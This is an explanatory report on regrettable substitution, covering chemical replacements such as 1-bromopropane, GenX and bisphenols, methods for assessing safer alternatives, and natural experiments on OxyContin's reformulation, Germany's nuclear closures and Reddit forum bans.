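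Later studies made the link between 1-bromopropane and nerve damage clearer. *Neurologic Abnormalities in Workers of a 1-Bromopropane Factory* (2004) compared women who worked at the factory with women of the same age at a beer factory. In a tuning-fork test, 15 of the exposed workers and none of the beer workers had reduced feeling in their feet. Majersik, Caravati and Steffens (2007), in *Severe neurotoxicity associated with exposure to the solvent 1-bromopropane*, described six people who glued foam cushions. Average exposure at their workplace over a seven-hour period was 108 parts per million (ppm), more than four times the 25 ppm limit proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Two years later, the two worst-affected workers had barely improved, and three of the six still had chronic nerve pain.

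The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) added two cases in *Neurologic Illness Associated with Occupational Exposure to the Solvent 1-Bromopropane* (2008). One was an electronics worker whose plant had used the solvent for three years. The other was a New Jersey dry cleaner who had just switched from perchloroethylene, the industry's standard solvent and a possible carcinogen. He filled his machine with 50 to 60 gallons of the new solvent without wearing protective equipment. Within two days of first using it, he had headaches, blurred vision and twitching muscles. He kept using it, but with better ventilation and protective equipment.

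Jacobs and colleagues write that severe cases emerged within months of companies adopting 1-bromopropane. That was true of the dry cleaner, but five of the six cushion gluers had worked with it for three years. A short trial would probably have caught only some of the harm.

Regulators took much longer to respond. In 2007, EPA accepted 1-bromopropane as a replacement for ozone-depleting solvents in industrial cleaning. The agency proposed rejecting the chemical for adhesives, where workers breathe in more of it, and neither decision covered dry cleaning. In 2024, 25 years after the North Carolina cases, EPA was still taking comments on proposed restrictions, according to its page *Risk Management for 1-Bromopropane (1-BP)*.

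### PFOA and GenX

Manufacturers used PFOA, a PFAS chemical, to make non-stick coatings. In 2006, eight companies agreed with the EPA to work towards eliminating it by 2015. DuPont replaced it with GenX, a related chemical that has a shorter carbon chain and leaves the human body much faster. Commercial production of GenX began in 2009, and by 2016 researchers had reported it in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, a source of drinking water downstream of the factory.

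EPA's assessments of the two chemicals each give a reference dose, the amount a person could take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk of harm. A lower reference dose means a more toxic chemical or a more cautious estimate.

| EPA assessment | Chemical | Reference dose (nanograms per kg of body weight per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | PFOA | 20 |
| 2018 (draft) | GenX | 80 |
| 2021 | GenX | 3 |
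| 2024 | PFOA | 0.03 |

By EPA's figures, GenX looked four times safer than PFOA in 2018 but almost seven times more dangerous in 2021. Since 2024, PFOA has looked 100 times more dangerous than GenX. A company choosing between them on the latest figures would have reversed its decision twice in six years, although neither chemical had changed.

The current figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. For PFOA, EPA used studies of people, including children who responded less well to vaccines. For GenX, it used studies of liver damage in mice and divided the result by 3,000 to allow for uncertainty, compared with 10 for PFOA. More research could raise the GenX figure by reducing that uncertainty, or lower it by finding harm at doses nobody has tested.

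GenX, which replaced PFOA, is one of the best-known examples of a regrettable substitution, but based on the 2024 figures, it may not meet the stricter definition used here. As a rough guide, people would have to take in 100 times as much GenX as PFOA before the switch made things worse. GenX could still harm people who drink it.

Limits for other chemicals have also fallen with further study. Srebny and colleagues report that the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. In 2008, manufacturers and professional bodies recommended workplace limits of 10 to 100 ppm for 1-bromopropane. One professional body now recommends 0.1 ppm, according to *Occupational Exposures in Commercial Laundry and Dry Cleaning Industries* (2023). The difference between the limits for an old chemical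 and its replacement therefore partly reflects how thoroughly scientists have studied each.

### Flame retardants

Researchers found that pentaBDE, a brominated flame retardant used in furniture foam, was building up in breast milk, and its American manufacturer stopped making it at the end of 2004. Some furniture makers switched to chlorinated tris, an organophosphate that clothing companies had stopped using in children's pyjamas in 1977 after laboratory tests suggested that it damages DNA. California listed chlorinated tris as a carcinogen in 2011. *The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* (Landrigan, Raps and colleagues, 2023) lists both brominated and organophosphate flame retardants among the highly toxic additives in plastics. This does not establish which group is worse, but it makes the switch hard to call an improvement.

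### How often substitution goes wrong

These four cases cannot show how often substitution fails, because writers on chemical safety cite them as examples of failure. A replacement that harms nobody produces no case reports, and a modest improvement rarely makes the news. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a complete list of restricted chemicals, a record of what replaced each one and in what quantity, and comparable evidence on the original chemicals and their replacements. Hansen and colleagues accepted few alleged risk tradeoffs as real in their review, which is a reason not to assume the rate is high.

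Classifying alternatives from existing lists is quicker, but it has the serious weakness of missing hazards that nobody has studied. *An Overview of Potential Alternatives for the Multiple Uses of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2025) classifies an alternative to PFAS as a regrettable substitute if it already appears on certain European or international lists of hazardous or restricted substances. An alternative that appears only on other lists of concern is a potential regrettable substitute, and one that appears on none of the lists is a substitute "without presently identified concerns". The last label doesn't claim that these substitutes are safe, but because the group can include unstudied chemicals, a count based on these lists would probably understate failures among the newest products.

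In the comparison by Srebny and colleagues, 13 of the 26 alternatives had a higher total score than BPA and 13 had a lower one. But a lower score does not make a chemical safer, as BP-MIBK shows, and this rough count gives a rarely used chemical the same weight as BPS. A European research partnership had picked 25 of the 26 as priorities for study, so they may not be typical. The result is evidence that replacing BPA with another bisphenol is risky, but it is only weak evidence about substitution in general.

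The most promising alternative in that study was TMCD, which is used to make plastics. It had no specific effect in any of the six tests, and it took more than 100 times as much TMCD as BPA to poison cells. The European Food Safety Authority had earlier judged, from cell and animal data, that TMCD does not damage genes. TMCD is the alternative least like BPA in structure, and manufacturers cannot simply swap one for the other. Srebny and colleagues caution that TMCD is only one ingredient of the finished plastic, which could still release other harmful substances.

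Matches are an older example of a substitution that proved successful in use. In the nineteenth century, white phosphorus gave match workers "phossy jaw", a disease that destroyed the jawbone. French factories switched to a much less toxic compound, phosphorus sesquisulfide, in 1898, and an international agreement in 1906 banned white phosphorus in matches. Phossy jaw then almost disappeared from the industry. People could tell that the replacement had worked because the disease was easy to recognise and struck a known group of workers. A small change in the rate of a common cancer would be much harder to detect.

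### Recurring causes

Companies often replace a chemical with a similar one to avoid a complex redesign, which may also require more investment, according to *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* (2024). Dry cleaners, many of them very small businesses, faced this choice when replacing perchloroethylene. According to *Perchloroethylene and Dry Cleaning* (2021), 1-bromopropane was the only alternative that worked in their existing machines, while the others required expensive new ones.

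Even this drop-in replacement required dry cleaners to replace rubber seals, adjust heating cycles and improve ventilation, according to CDC. The air in some New Jersey shops that switched contained too much 1-bromopropane, and researchers suspected that ageing machines were leaking and that owners had not made the modifications. In the formula for net risk, part of that exposure counts as harm from the switch itself.

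Chemicals with similar structures can have similar hazards, because the property that makes a chemical useful may contribute to the harm. The chemical that develops the print on a receipt must be able to give up a proton, and some acidic bisphenols disrupt a cell's energy supply by carrying protons across membranes. Every alternative that Srebny and colleagues considered suitable for receipts had at least one specific effect. A different structure does not guarantee safety. Hexane is also hazardous, though its structure has little in common with those of the chlorinated solvents it replaced.

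Rules that name a single substance make close substitutes more attractive. Escher (2026), in *The Dose Makes the Poison*, complains that regulators initially presume a slightly altered version of a hazardous chemical to be safe. After restrictions on PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, thousands of replacement products reached the market. Escher, who also worked on the BPA comparison, wants regulators to assess chemicals in groups. This would close the loophole, but it could treat quite different chemicals alike. BP-MIBK, for instance, is about 70 times as potent as BPF at the oestrogen receptor. A group rule therefore needs to let manufacturers show that one member is safer.

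Gaps in the evidence favour new products, and regulation can widen those gaps. The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, requires more safety data as sales grow. Dosunmu and colleagues point out that a substance sold at 1 to 10 tonnes a year may have no data on long-term toxicity or harm to development. Escher, Altenburger and colleagues (2023), in *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods*, explain that when several new chemicals replace an old one, each starts at a low volume and so faces weaker requirements. The rule makes sense for limiting exposure to any one chemical, but buyers have the least information when they are deciding whether to switch.

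Missing data cannot explain every case, because some substitutes were already known to be hazardous. Scientists had known since 1964 that hexane damages nerves, and it had already injured workers in printing plants, sandal shops and furniture factories. The evidence against chlorinated tris was also decades old when furniture makers adopted it. In 2001, Wilson proposed including specialists in workers' health when writing environmental rules, so that someone would check what mechanics would breathe.

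## How chemical safety compares replacements before choosing one

Wilson proposed checking what mechanics would breathe before a rule pushed garages towards a new solvent. That check is one part of an alternatives assessment. The National Research Council set out the full procedure in 13 steps in 2014, drawing on ten earlier frameworks and more than 20 years of practice. Most of the steps could have caught a mistake someone had already made.

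An alternatives assessment identifies which option is safer and still does the job at an acceptable cost. Regulators have long relied on a different tool, risk assessment, to determine whether a chemical is safe enough at a given level of exposure. The distinction comes from *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* (2017), a review that the Canadian government commissioned from the Lowell Center for Sustainable Production, a university research group.

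### The 13 steps

In step 1, the organisation only names the chemical that has raised concern. In step 2, it decides whom to consult and writes down its goals and decision rules, such as rejecting anything that harms unborn children. Setting the rules early makes it harder to bend them later in favour of a convenient product. Consultation gives a say to people the switch may affect. It might have exposed the danger of hexane, since mechanics could have described how they used brake cleaner.

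Step 2 also requires assessors to define what the chemical does before they look for a replacement. *Scoping, Problem Formulation, and Identifying Alternatives*, a chapter of the same National Academies report, gives the example of solvents that remove grease from metal. A Massachusetts institute that started from the function considered water-based cleaners, ultrasound and ways of cutting metal that made degreasing unnecessary. Sometimes nobody needs the function at all, as with some antimicrobials in hand soap. Defining the function first helps assessors avoid defaulting to a drop-in replacement, as manufacturers did when they replaced BPA with BPS.

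In step 3, assessors list the possible alternatives, discard the unworkable ones and record why. The committee warns against discarding a promising candidate because of a data gap that someone could fill. If step 4 shows that no suitable alternative exists, the organisation starts researching a new one (step 13). Without that option, a company may feel obliged to choose the least bad product on the market.

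Step 5 covers physical and chemical properties, such as how easily a substance evaporates or dissolves. This information is cheap and quick to get, and it can reveal problems early. *Life cycle based alternatives assessment (LCAA) for chemical substitution* (Fantke, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how MTBE, a petrol additive that replaced a toxic lead compound, contaminated groundwater because it dissolves so well in water.

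Step 6 has three parts:

- **Harm to people.** Assessors look at the full range of health effects, including those that had nothing to do with the original complaint. California's air-quality rules were not about nerve damage, so a check limited to air pollution would have missed what hexane does to nerves.
- **Harm to wildlife.** Fantke and colleagues describe a seed treatment that was toxic to people and possibly carcinogenic. Its replacement, imidacloprid, has been linked to the loss of colonies of pollinating insects.
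- **Comparative exposure.** Assessors judge whether people would take in about as much of the alternative as of the original, or more, or less. They may need detailed modelling if the answer is more. Exposure also depends on use, as with 1-bromopropane in adhesives and in industrial cleaning.

Step 7 combines these results. To count as safer, an alternative should normally be no worse than the original on the harm that prompted the assessment, and it should do less harm overall. The committee let each organisation define "less harm overall" because the definition depends on value judgements. It also acknowledged that the first condition can exclude an option that is much better in other respects. Such an option could still lower net risk, so the condition is better used as a warning than as a veto.

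In step 8, assessors consider harm at other times and places, such as pollution downstream of the factory that makes the alternative. GenX reached the Cape Fear River this way. In step 9, they can choose to add a full life-cycle assessment, a performance test or an economic assessment. Performance can affect safety because a weaker product may wear out sooner and require more material. Cost helps assessors predict what people will adopt, as the dry cleaners' choice of 1-bromopropane illustrates.

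Steps 10 and 11 produce a list of acceptable alternatives and, if necessary, a ranking. Jacobs and colleagues distinguish two ways to compare the options. In a sequential comparison, assessors drop any option that fails on the first criterion, often health, before considering the next. In a simultaneous comparison, they weigh the criteria together, so a strength on one can make up for a weakness on another. The sequential method prevents a company from accepting a carcinogen because it saves energy, but it can eliminate the best option overall for narrowly failing one test.

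Step 12 is to make the switch, with a plan for reducing known problems and watching for unexpected ones. Such a plan could have required New Jersey's dry cleaners to modify their machines before filling them with a new solvent, and to measure the air afterwards.

### What "safer" has to mean at a minimum

Few companies have the staff for all of this, so the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, set out a minimum in its *Guidance on Key Considerations for the Identification and Selection of Safer Chemical Alternatives* (2021). An alternative is "safer" under this guidance if it is preferable to the existing option in both hazard and potential for exposure.

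Assessors first consider the concerns of the people affected and write down their decision rules. They then reject any candidate on certain official lists, such as the World Health Organization's list of carcinogens. The OECD stresses that a chemical's absence from these lists is not evidence that it is safe, because official bodies have evaluated only some chemicals.

The remaining candidates go through a comparison on ten hazards:

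- For people, these are cancer, genetic damage, harm to reproduction, poisoning from short-term exposure and organ damage from repeated exposure.
- For the environment, they are short-term and long-term toxicity to aquatic life, build-up in living things and slow breakdown.
- The only physical hazard is flammability.

Assessors then compare exposure and weigh the two sets of results together.

The OECD lists nerve damage and hormone disruption among the further hazards to consider if resources allow, beyond its minimum set. Nerve damage is the main harm from hexane and 1-bromopropane, and hormone disruption is the main harm from the bisphenols. Assessing only the minimum set would still catch some of these harms, because organ damage from repeated exposure can include nerve damage, and hormone disruption may show up as harm to reproduction. But an assessor would need the right long-term studies,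 which a new chemical often lacks.

### How a score can account for missing data

Jacobs and colleagues found few methods for dealing with data gaps. One is GreenScreen, a widely used scoring tool from the non-profit Clean Production Action. According to Rossi (2009), it was developed partly because the EPA's method set out hazards clearly but was designed not to show which alternative was preferable.

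GreenScreen assigns each chemical one of four benchmarks. Benchmark 1 means avoid, Benchmark 2 means use but search for something safer, Benchmark 3 means use, though there is room for improvement, and Benchmark 4 means prefer. A chemical with too little data gets a U, for "unspecified".

The assessor rates each hazard from measured data if possible. Under Clean Production Action's *GreenScreen for Safer Chemicals Hazard Assessment Guidance* (2026), an assessor who lacks such data can use measurements from a suitable similar chemical or estimates from a computer model. If the information is still insufficient, the assessor records a data gap. The assessor then uses the known hazards to set a preliminary benchmark and checks whether there is enough data to support it.

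Clean Production Action's *GreenScreen v1.4* (2018) requires data on at least four of five major health hazards before a chemical can receive a Benchmark 3 score, and the 2026 version keeps the same scoring rules. The example below applies that requirement to three invented solvents. Solvents A and B have low hazards in every category not shown in the table, while solvent C is untested in most of them.

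| Hazard | Solvent A | Solvent B | Solvent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Low | Low | Data gap |
| Genetic damage | Low | Low | Low |
| Harm to fertility | Moderate | Low | Data gap |
| Harm to unborn children | Low | Data gap | Data gap |
| Hormonal activity | Low | Data gap | Data gap |
| Benchmark if gaps are ignored | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Final benchmark | 2 | 2 | U |

GreenScreen limits how well a chemical can score when data are missing. If a buyer ignored the gaps, solvent C would tie for first place based on a single health test. Solvent B has data on only three of the five hazards, so it cannot reach Benchmark 3 and drops to Benchmark 2, provided it meets that level's looser data requirements. Solvent C has too little data even for Benchmark 2. A chemical can get a bad score with less data, because a high hazard for cancer alone puts it in Benchmark 1.

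Solvents A and B have the same score for different reasons. A has a known moderate hazard, and more testing is unlikely to change that finding. Two more tests could raise B to Benchmark 4 or lower it to Benchmark 1. A buyer who can wait should therefore pay for those tests before choosing. A buyer who looked only at the final benchmark would not know to do this.

A U is harder to interpret because solvent C could still be safer than a Benchmark 1 chemical already in use. A company that automatically rejects every U may therefore keep using something more harmful. The OECD gives "consider only chemicals with data for my key endpoints" as an example of a clear decision rule, but this rule has the same drawback.

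The best-studied relative of a drop-in replacement is often the chemical it replaces. Filling gaps with data from similar chemicals is therefore also useful because the replacement may get the original's bad ratings until someone shows that it is different. This works less well for an alternative with an unfamiliar structure, because it has no close relative with data to use.

### Who has to do the assessment

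The Lowell Center found over 30 policies and programmes with provisions on informed substitution, but only a small subset required or promoted alternatives assessments. Three programmes assign the duty to assess alternatives in different ways.

| Programme | Who assesses the alternatives | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU authorisation under REACH | A company that wants to keep using a listed hazardous substance | When it applies for permission |
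| California's Safer Consumer Products programme | The companies responsible for a listed product that contains a chemical of concern | After the state lists the product, and before it decides on restrictions |
| Safer Products for Washington | The state | Before it restricts a chemical in a product |

Under REACH, according to the National Academies' *Existing Frameworks and Approaches*, a company applying to keep using a substance must draw up a timetable for action if it finds a suitable substitute, and the authorities decide whether to let it continue. Because the applicant wants to keep the substance, it has a reason to find fault with the alternatives. A company that stops using the substance doesn't need authorisation, so this procedure doesn't make it assess the replacement, even though a regrettable substitution can only happen when a company switches. EU restrictions partly fill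 this gap, because the authorities that propose them must carry out a similar analysis of alternatives.

In the first phase of California's process, companies identify possible alternatives and ask whether the product needs the chemical or any replacement for it. In the second, they study the remaining options in much more depth, including exposure and effects over the product's life. The assessment comes before the restriction, but companies still judge their own products.

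In Washington State, the assessors are officials with no product of their own to defend. The state publishes its criteria for "safer", including how much data it requires on an alternative. Taxpayers pay for the assessments, and officials may know less than a manufacturer about whether an alternative would work in a particular product.

The Lowell Center concluded that regulation remains the main reason companies substitute chemicals. It advised governments to link any restriction to an evaluation of alternatives, with explicit criteria for "safer", and to promote assessments long before restrictions arrive. Early assessment is especially useful because a company facing a deadline has less time to fill data gaps. The center also advised governments to combine regulation with other incentives and to help companies with research, training and technical advice.

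### Objections to assessing alternatives

A full assessment takes time, money and expertise, and these demands can stall a decision. SETAC's *Chemical Alternatives Assessment* (2023), a paper from an international society of environmental scientists, lists the resources required among the biggest challenges and notes that any one part can be a tremendous task. Four years after California's rules took effect in October 2013, the Lowell Center reported that nobody had yet carried out an assessment under them. Some of that delay may have come before any analysis could start, because companies have no duty under the rules until the state lists their product.

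SETAC recommends working in stages and collecting more data only where it would help distinguish the options. Weis (2016), in *The Value of Alternatives Assessment*, likewise calls for processes that are "thoughtful yet efficient". If the old chemical is seriously harming workers, the company can stop using it first and finish the comparison afterwards.

Several frameworks allow assessors to choose an alternative mainly on hazard, usually assuming that exposure stays roughly constant if people use the new chemical in the same way as the old one. A lower hazard then means a lower risk. This assumption is reasonable for two similar solvents in the same machine, but it fails when the chemicals behave differently.

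Fantke and colleagues propose calculating a hazard quotient for harms other than cancer. It divides the dose that a user takes in, *D*, by the reference dose, *RfD*:

*HQ* = *D* / *RfD*.

A result below 1 means that the user's intake is below the reference dose. Suppose one flooring additive has a reference dose of 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day, and another has a reference dose of 50. If residents take in 2 micrograms per kilogram per day of the first and 100 of the second, because the second escapes from the floor more easily, the quotients are 0.2 for the first and 2 for the second. Only their intake of the second exceeds the reference dose, even though that dose is five times as high.

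Eighteen of the 20 frameworks that Jacobs and colleagues reviewed considered exposure, but most of those relied on indirect measures, such as the amount of a chemical sold. Fantke and colleagues recommend a quick estimate of users' exposure in every case, followed by studies of supply chains and whole products only where the alternatives differ substantially. When they tested this on additives in vinyl flooring, most of the harm to health came from the period of use, so the quick estimate was generally enough, but we can't tell from one case study how often that will be true.

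**Dependence on industry data.** The sources that frameworks most often recommend include manufacturers and suppliers' safety data sheets, and companies may keep relevant data confidential. Public disclosure lets outsiders check a company's conclusions. *Make substitution happen* (2018), from the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), points out that REACH registration has produced a large set of data that anyone can use to compare substances. But outsiders still depend on the tests that companies chose or were required to run.

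Regulators can also restrict a family of related chemicals together, as Escher recommends, instead of comparing its members one at a time. This choice can come as early as step 2 of the National Research Council's framework. If assessors define the problem as the flame retardant pentaBDE, its close relative decaBDE is a possible replacement, but defining the problem as all flame retardants of that type rules out decaBDE from the start.

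Class-based rules are quick, but they don't protect against a hazardous replacement from outside the class, such as hexane in place of a chlorinated solvent. The two approaches therefore work better together. Washington's criteria combine them, with separate requirements for alternatives within the same class.

### Whether assessments change what people choose

Jacobs and colleagues found dozens of published assessments, but companies do not routinely publish their own, so direct evidence is limited. SETAC reports that an assessment rarely uncovers an outstanding solution that the market has missed, and that adopting the chosen alternative is often the hardest part. Companies may need new equipment, a new formula or more training, and the best option may not yet be available in large enough quantities.

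The way assessors combine their results can also affect the outcome. Two case studies in one of the frameworks reviewed by Jacobs and colleagues, from the University of California, Los Angeles, applied sequential and simultaneous methods and showed that the choice between them could change the result. Two careful teams with the same data could therefore recommend different products, so assessors have good reason to settle the decision rules before seeing the scores.

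EPA's programme for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, another of the 20 frameworks, compared risks use by use when it assessed 1-bromopropane, and so treated adhesives more strictly than industrial cleaning. A hazard ranking alone would have treated both uses alike. But the assessment came about eight years after the North Carolina cases, and EPA later proposed restricting the chemical it had accepted.

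Researchers could test whether assessments reduce harm by comparing workers' health over time at companies that gave up the same chemical, some after an assessment and some without one. Companies that assess alternatives may also have better ventilation, so the comparison would need to account for such differences.

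## Natural experiments: what happened when other products were withdrawn or restricted

Researchers in other fields have made comparisons of this kind by studying events that changed the supply of a product for some people more than for others. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. Although nobody assigned the groups on purpose, researchers can use the less affected group to estimate roughly what would have happened without the change. They can then estimate the difference in harm between the old product and its replacement, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A doctor's report on six poisoned cushion gluers can't provide that estimate, because it doesn't show how many people the old solvent would have harmed.

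The studies below concern a painkiller, nuclear power and internet forums. None involves an AI system, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pill and snorted or injected the powder to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the old pill and replaced it with one that turns gummy when crushed. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years, while heroin deaths in the United States rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

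National figures alone can't show that the new pill caused those deaths, because state and federal governments were also tightening the rules on opioids. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compared states. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse had been most common. Two invented states illustrate the method.

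| | Earlier OxyContin misuse | Heroin deaths per 100,000, 2009 | Heroin deaths per 100,000, 2013 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| State B | 0.9% | 1.0 | 3.25 | 2.25 |

Anything that affected both states equally, such as cheaper heroin nationwide, drops out when we subtract one rise from the other. The remaining 1.25 deaths per 100,000 are associated with the extra half a percentage point of misuse. This method is called difference-in-differences. The figures are invented, but they match what Alpert and colleagues found in the real states, where each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 by 2013. In a state of five million people, half a point would mean about 63 more deaths that year.

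The result held up well when Alpert and colleagues tested other explanations. Before 2010, heroin deaths were about as common in high-misuse states as in low-misuse ones, and were rising no faster. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the later increase. The result also did not depend on Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely. Heroin deaths nationally rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013, and Alpert and colleagues estimate that deaths would have risen by only 21% without the new pill. The 21% figure is for a state where nobody had misused OxyContin. No such state exists, so the researchers present 80% as an upper limit on the new pill's share of the rise.

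Using monthly data, *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) found that oxycodone consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the US government tracks showed a similar downturn that quarter, so a general crackdown is an unlikely cause.

Whether the new pill raised total risk depends on how many deaths it prevented. Evans and colleagues concluded that one heroin death replaced each opioid death avoided. Alpert and colleagues found no statistically detectable change in total overdose deaths. Their estimates lean towards an increase but are too imprecise to rule out a modest fall. A switch that leaves as many people dead as before is a regrettable substitution under the definition used here, even though the new pill was harder to misuse than the old one.

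The conclusion could change with a longer follow-up. Alpert and colleagues tracked deaths for three years, and most of the people affected in that time were already misusing opioids. They point out that a pill that is hard to crush may also keep people from starting to misuse them, a benefit that would take longer to appear.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and two more by the end of 2017. Nuclear plants had been supplying about a quarter of the country's electricity. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates the effect of the closures using a machine-learning model trained on records of electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output. The model predicts how much each plant would have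 produced in each hour, with the closures and without them.

Coal plants and imported electricity covered most of the shortfall. The working paper estimated the cost to German producers and consumers at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from these deaths. The death toll in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* comes from the earlier version, so it deserves some caution.

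Closing reactors also lowers the risk of an accident and leaves less waste to store. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think these benefits outweighed the harm. In Graham and Wiener's terms, the closures were a risk transformation because they replaced a small chance of disaster near reactors with pollution deaths near coal plants.

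A before-and-after comparison would have missed the harm, because German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010. Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled over the same period, and the additional deaths come from coal that it would have stopped burning if the reactors had stayed on. The estimate therefore depends on a model of what would have happened without the closures. If the closures led Germany to build wind and solar farms faster than it otherwise would have, the harm was smaller than estimated.

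In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues cite evidence that people greatly overestimate how likely a nuclear accident is and how many people it would kill, and they suggest that deaths from air pollution attract less notice. Nobody can tell which deaths from lung or heart disease resulted from closing a reactor, so there is no incident to report.

Japan's nuclear shutdown did harm partly by leading people to use less energy. According to Jarvis and colleagues, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found in 2019 that the shutdown raised electricity prices, and that more people died in very cold weather because they cut their energy use.

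### Banned forums on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site made up of thousands of forums called subreddits. When Reddit closes one, its members can move to other subreddits or leave for another website, so this case is the closest of the three to people leaving an AI service.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities that moved from Reddit to replacement websites set up by their organisers. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame their looks for their lack of a partner, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one line to the daily figures before the move and another to those after it, leaving out the 15 days on either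 side of the move, and measured the jump between the lines.

The researchers measured toxicity with a Google program that scores how rude or disrespectful a post is. They looked mainly at posts about each community's usual targets, such as leftists or feminism. They also matched 8,651 members of r/The_Donald and 286 members of r/Incels who kept the same username on the new site.

| Change on moving to the new site | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
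|---|---|---|
| Posts a day | −55% | −73% |
| Posts per active user a day | +31% | +123% |
| Toxic share of posts about usual targets | +42% | No significant change |
| Toxic share of posts by matched users | +32% | No significant change |

The people who moved had already been unusually active, which explains the rise in posts per user. The matched users posted less on the new sites than they had on Reddit, so the ban does not seem to have angered members into posting more. The rise in toxicity among former members of r/The_Donald is harder to explain by who moved, because it appears when we compare the same people before and after. But that comparison leaves out anyone who had no toxic posts in one of the two periods, so it misses people who stopped altogether.

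Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the result may be a smaller but more extreme community, and that it is unclear whether this is an improvement. If posts fall by 55% and the toxic share rises by 42%, the number of toxic posts falls by about 36% (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). This assumes that the toxic share rose equally in posts on every subject, and that harm depends on the number of toxic posts. The second assumption may not hold, because a small group that plans violence could do more damage than a large one that trades insults.

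The drop in posting may not have lasted either. The percentages in the table show only the change at the time of the move. The researchers' fitted lines put the new Incels site at about 4,700 posts a day four months later, compared with an average of about 3,600 on the subreddit before the ban. The researchers still count this as a reduction because the subreddit had been growing so fast. The Trump site also regained its lost posts, although this recovery disappears if we leave out the weeks after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. The study had no similar unbanned community for comparison, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the ban from the effects of other events in those months.

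*Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) examines Reddit's ban of about 2,000 subreddits on 29 June 2020, when it changed its rules on hateful content. Reddit did not ban the subreddits' members. The study covers about 189,000 people who had commented in 112 of the larger banned forums earlier that year. It compares their comments elsewhere on Reddit with those of other users, before and after the ban. As a further check, it repeats the analysis on members of similar forums that Reddit had left open.

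After the ban, former members used about 20% fewer slurs per comment. Most of the drop remained in comparisons of people commenting under the same post, so it didn't come mainly from members moving to politer forums. Former members were no more likely than other users to leave Reddit, and the most committed ones commented slightly more than before. They talked to one another more for about a week, probably about the ban, and then went back to normal. So the banned communities don't seem to have regrouped elsewhere on Reddit.

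Slurs fell by about the same amount among people who had spent most of their time in the banned forums and among those who had barely visited. We would normally expect a ban to change the forums' heaviest users most, so this result should make us less confident that the ban caused the fall. Di Lizia and Shevchenko infer that any exposure to such a forum affects how people write, which is possible. The slur count also misses hateful comments written in ordinary words.

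### How both Reddit findings can be true

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured what people wrote on the new websites, while Di Lizia and Shevchenko measured what they wrote on Reddit. If someone who used both became more polite on Reddit and more hostile elsewhere, each study would have recorded only one of those changes. The studies also used different measures, and an obscene insult that contains no slur can score high for toxicity without adding to a slur count.

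Neither study gives the total number of hateful comments across Reddit and other websites. Suppose that members of a Reddit forum write 1,000 hateful comments a week there and 200 elsewhere on Reddit. After Reddit bans the forum, their hateful comments on the rest of the site fall by 20%, to 160. If they write 600 on a new website, the total falls from 1,200 to 760. If they write 1,100 there, it rises to 1,260, but Reddit's own figures are the same in both cases. Di Lizia and Shevchenko acknowledge that they cannot see other platforms. They point out that Parler, a social network popular with the American right, gained users when Twitter tightened its rules that year but showed no significant increase after Reddit's ban.

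A deployer or developer that counts failures only in its own system likewise misses any that occur after users switch to another. Its record improves when users with dangerous requests leave, wherever they go next.

### When a withdrawal is likely to go wrong

Withdrawing a product does more harm if people still want what it provided. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey that asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded to the new pill. A third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that group had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs. Alpert told the American Economic Association that treating the underlying demand might work better than disrupting the supply of a single drug. German households likewise still needed the same amount of electricity after the reactors closed.

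How easily people can get the alternative also matters. Evans and colleagues tested this by dividing states into four groups, according to whether heroin deaths and oxycodone use had been above or below the median before 2010. They treated earlier heroin deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to find. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, but most in states above the median on both measures.

Reddit's search and front page had brought the forums new members, and the replacement websites attracted fewer at first. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a site that is going to ban a community should do so early, while there are fewer people to move.

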